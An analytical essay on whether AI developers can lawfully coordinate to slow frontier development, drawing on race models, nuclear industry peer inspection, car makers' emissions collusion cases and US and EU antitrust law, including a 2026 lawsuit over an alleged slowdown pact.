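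Even delaying Anthropic's arrival by a full six weeks would lower the risk only slightly in Gan's race, from 75% to about 74% at the value he gives a month of delay. If all three developers arrived six weeks later, the risk would fall to about 72%.

Anthropic's other new measure, a waiting period, may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to develop better ones. Lifland's group estimated that if this continued throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every improvement in a model, the group estimated, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a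 half to five. A waiting period should also be fairly easy for an embedded evaluator to check, since it depends on a date and on what a particular model is doing.

Lifland doesn't think measures of this size are enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore need an international agreement. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

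Amodei argues that a developer can influence its rivals without any agreement, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Gan's model has no competition for staff, so it would miss this effect. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company, and it covers only practices that attract employees. A rival could copy all of those without slowing down.

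### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

The American nuclear industry has policed itself for much longer. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined.

About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching how people work, then grades the plant. The institute keeps the grade from the public but presents it to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that executives strongly disliked being near the bottom in front of their peers.

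The nuclear companies cooperated mainly because an accident at one plant could harm them all. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute to the damages if a large accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. In the terms of the race models, each company bore part of the hazard the others created, so it had a reason to inspect them.

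Peer pressure wasn't always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. The institute's criticism had far more effect when a regulator could close the plant. The industry's insurer also considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a plant money.

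American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, going from less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. The institute was not the only cause, because the regulator also tightened its rules and better operators took over many plants.

AI developers share some of these conditions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation. He proposes that a few major developers buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. They would then pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to demand precautions. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts this would happen unless the government required it.

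The greatest difference is competition. When the institute began, most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another company how they ran a plant. They could also usually pass the cost of improvements on to customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its research for two weeks could lose its lead. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, but they can't put as much pressure on a chief executive as a room full of competitors who know the grades can.

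The institute also never had to ask its members to hold back. A well-run reactor shuts down less often and produces more electricity to sell, so most of what the inspectors wanted was profitable in the long run. Similar inspections could help AI developers secure their models and test them properly, since a theft or an embarrassing failure would cost them money as well. But an agreement on pace requires a developer to give up a possible lead, and in Gan's race the gain from secretly breaking such an agreement is about 70%. Unless a regulator can stop a training run, a low grade at an annual meeting is unlikely to outweigh that gain.

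## When does cooperation turn into collusion against safety?

Nuclear companies inspected one another because an accident at any plant could hurt them all. When the harm falls on other people, rivals may gain more by agreeing to be less careful. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have each accused car makers of making such agreements about exhaust emissions.

### Smog in California

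In the early 1950s, scientists recognised that cars were a source of smog in Los Angeles, and California officials pressed the industry to act. In 1955 the American car makers agreed to share technical data on pollution controls and to license their patents to each other for free. They also agreed not to publish their findings or offer a new device to the public unless they all consented, according to Judge Manuel Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

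The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes one device in the suit, a $5 to $10 part that fed unburned gas from the crankcase back into the engine. The department alleged that the companies could have installed it a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It said the companies then installed those controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

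The car makers denied wrongdoing and settled before trial. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and the settlement took eight months to negotiate. Under the settlement, which the court approved in October 1969, the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they accepted limits on their future cooperation.

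The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, prohibited agreements to hold back a device or delay its installation, but still allowed joint research. The companies had to license the patents from their 1955 pool to anyone, royalty-free. They also could not agree to withhold their individual views from regulators, who often depend on an industry to tell them what is technically possible. If every company gives the same answer, regulators don't learn that one of them could do better.

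States and cities later asked the courts to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. Judge Real refused. He assumed for the sake of argument that there had been some agreement to delay, but wrote that antitrust law exists to protect competition. An appeals court agreed because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). Antitrust law could therefore stop the companies from cooperating to delay, but it didn't make them clean up the air.

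### Clean enough, but no cleaner

Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, dates this conduct from June 2009 to October 2014.

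The Commission found that the companies had avoided competing to make cars cleaner than the emission limits required. Each company could be more confident that its rivals would not release a noticeably cleaner car. The decision did not rest on cars that broke the limits. According to DieselNet, a website about diesel emissions, this was the first EU cartel ban based solely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

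All the companies acknowledged their involvement and settled. EFE's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reports that Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue much of the companies' other joint work. The companies had jointly developed software for dosing AdBlue, but each adapted it to its own cars. They had standardised the filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. They had also written minimum quality requirements for parts, though each company could demand more.

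The same distinction could apply to a safety pact between AI developers. If the pact set a minimum amount of testing, any member could still do more. But if members needed one another's consent to publish a safety finding or adopt a stronger safeguard, as the American car makers did with their devices, the most reluctant member could hold everyone back.

### When competition makes firms safer

Suppose two firms, A and B, share a market worth 10. Extra safety costs a firm 2, and if only one firm pays for it, customers worth 3 move to that firm. The table lists A's payoff first.

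| | B has extra safety | B has basic safety |
|---|---|---|
| A has extra safety | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| A has basic safety | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each firm does better by offering extra safety whatever the other does, so both offer it and earn 3. If they agreed to offer only basic safety, each would earn 5. Such an agreement would remove the extra safety that competition produces here, whereas in the simple race between two developers, competition made both hasty and an agreement could have made them careful.

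Three quantities determine which way an agreement works:

- c is what extra safety costs a firm, after subtracting what the firm saves on its own accidents.
- m is the business the firm takes from its rival by being safer. It is negative if safety work slows the firm down and customers leave.
- d is the harm that the firm's extra safety spares its rival.

A firm deciding alone pays for extra safety if m is greater than the cost, c. Two firms deciding together pay if d is greater than c. They ignore m because one firm's gain is the other's loss. Competition therefore produces more safety than an agreement when m > c > d, and less when d > c > m. The cost stays at 2 in the next table.

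| Situation | m | d | Firms competing | Firms deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers prefer the safer firm, and an accident hurts only the firm that caused it | 3 | 0 | Extra safety | Basic safety |
| Customers prefer the faster firm, and a catastrophe hurts both firms | −1 | 4 | Basic safety | Extra safety |
| Customers prefer the safer firm, and a catastrophe hurts both firms | 3 | 4 | Extra safety | Extra safety |
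| Customers don't care about safety, and the harm falls on the public | 0 | 0 | Basic safety | Basic safety |

In the last situation, neither competition nor cooperation helps, and only a law or liability rule would change what the firms do. The American car makers argued that they had been in this position. Their lawyers' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (Williams, Hainline and colleagues, 1970) states that pollution controls made a car more expensive and affected its performance without making it easier to sell.

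If that were all, the companies would have had little reason to agree to delay. But regulators could have given them one. A company that showed that a device worked made it easier for California to require one on every car, which would cost its rivals money. This effect makes d negative in the formula. No court decided whether it was the companies' motive. They also had a good reason to cooperate on some things, since they all needed a reliable way to measure emissions.

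The AI race models mostly describe the second situation, in which speed wins the prize and a catastrophe hurts everyone. The market for today's AI products is partly like the first. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions may prefer one that makes fewer mistakes. Tsoy found that competition encourages safety when firms pay for their own accidents. Europe's top antitrust official took a similar view in September 2026, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

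Customers can judge how reliable a developer's released model is, but they can't see how carefully the same developer handles an unreleased one. An agreement to train new models more slowly might therefore reduce the danger, but an agreement not to advertise safety test results would remove one of the few rewards for being careful.

### Do research partners collude on sales?

The EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the European car case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong" (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*). Engineers who meet regularly to solve a shared problem can also discuss things they should be competing on.

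In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts tested whether research joint ventures lead their members to collude when selling their products. They couldn't observe secret agreements, so they looked at market shares. If joint research only lowers costs, the partners should sell more and gain market share. If the partners collude by selling less to raise the price, outsiders sell more and the partners' share can fall.

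For example, suppose three firms make the same product at a cost of 0.2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Two of them form a research venture.

| What the partners do | Their combined market share |
|---|---|
| Keep competing, with no savings from research | 67% |
| Keep competing, with costs cut to 0.1 | 77% |
| Collude, with no savings from research | 50% |
| Collude, with costs cut to 0 | 67% |

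A falling share is therefore a sign of collusion, but collusion can also occur when the share is steady, as in the last row, where the savings from research completely hide it.

Duso and his colleagues used the reports that American joint ventures had filed with the government. They corrected for firms' choices about whether to join a venture and how much to spend on research, since firms already losing ground might choose differently from the rest. They found robust evidence that large networks of direct competitors, which arise when the same firms belong to several ventures at once, made collusion more likely.

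The leading AI developers are building a network of this kind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information, and most of them also signed the White House Accord. The study covers sales in other industries, so it can't show that these developers would collude, least of all on safety. But it suggests that authorities should assess all the ties between a group of rivals together, because ventures that seem harmless separately may do harm in combination.

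### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, so a good motive is no defence. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses how these rules might apply to AI developers. Its discussion of pauses builds on a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers respond to a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities by stopping work on it and on similar models.

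| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building test models together | Probably low |
| Exchanging technical data | Higher if the data reveal prices or release dates |
| Pausing by individual choice, under public pressure | Little |
| Promising an outside auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Real, but developers could argue for the rule of reason |
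| Signing a contract with rivals to pause | Considerable, because courts could treat it as an output restriction |
| Agreeing on prices to pay for safety work, or dividing up customers | Very high, because both are normally illegal per se |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None |

Felstead also considers OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and start helping it. OpenAI could unilaterally stop competing without breaking section 1. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

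The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover developers that design safety tests together. It probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

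The agreements that slow the race most carry the greatest legal risk. A contract to limit capability research would be much harder to defend in court than an exchange of safety tests, which leaves each developer free to set its own pace.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000 for companies working with competitors. The guidelines included safety zones in which the agencies presumed cooperation was lawful. A research venture qualified only if at least three other independent projects could take its place, so the safety zone would not have protected an alliance of all the leading AI developers.

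The FTC and the Justice Department asked the public in February 2026 for ideas about new guidance on business collaborations, according to MLex's *US FTC, DOJ seek public input for guidance on business collaborations* (2026). They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how it would probably respond to a particular plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

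### What European law allows

The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, under Article 101 of one of its founding treaties. It exempts agreements that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which could exclude an alliance of the largest AI developers. Such an alliance would then have to show that its agreement met the four conditions. Shared safety tests might well meet them. A slowdown would be harder to justify, because it would delay improvements for customers to prevent a harm that may fall mostly on other people.

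### The dispute over an exemption

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he wrote that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, had already argued for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt developers that share information about threats. That exemption would be too narrow to cover an agreement on pace.

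Felstead supports a similar exemption for sharing information about risks. He also suggests changing the research law to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. He thinks most safety cooperation is probably already legal, but that uncertainty about the law alone could deter developers from cooperating.

By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to NTB's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing law gives developers more room than the debate suggests. Even if both are right about joint testing, a binding agreement to slow development could still need an exemption.

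On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, so asking for permission may have increased that risk.

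*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, so much depends on whether the public statements amount to an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely because they react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, statements like these could lead developers to pace without any contract. If courts treated such statements as an agreement, developers would lose one of the easiest ways to coordinate.

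Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

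### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Other critics think the leading developers want to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

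The critics are right that developers could profit from a slowdown even if AI were harmless. If the three firms that paid at the start of the earlier patent race agreed to spend almost nothing, one of them would still win the prize, and together they would save a third of the prize's value. A developer's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it believes AI is dangerous. But it isn't evidence of bad faith, because a developer that feared a catastrophe would support one too.

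Whether a slowdown keeps competitors out depends on which developers it binds. A slowdown that bound only today's leaders would give smaller developers time to catch up, just as a pact between two developers helps the outsider in Gan's race model. Customers could still be worse off, because they would wait longer for better models.

The leaders would be better protected if they could also secure rules that smaller companies struggle to meet. If every developer had to run safety tests that cost $1 billion a year, the tests would take about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but half the revenue of a developer that earned $2 billion. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would spare most small companies. It would still be a heavy burden for a small developer trying to build one of those models, but exempting that developer would leave a dangerous system untested.
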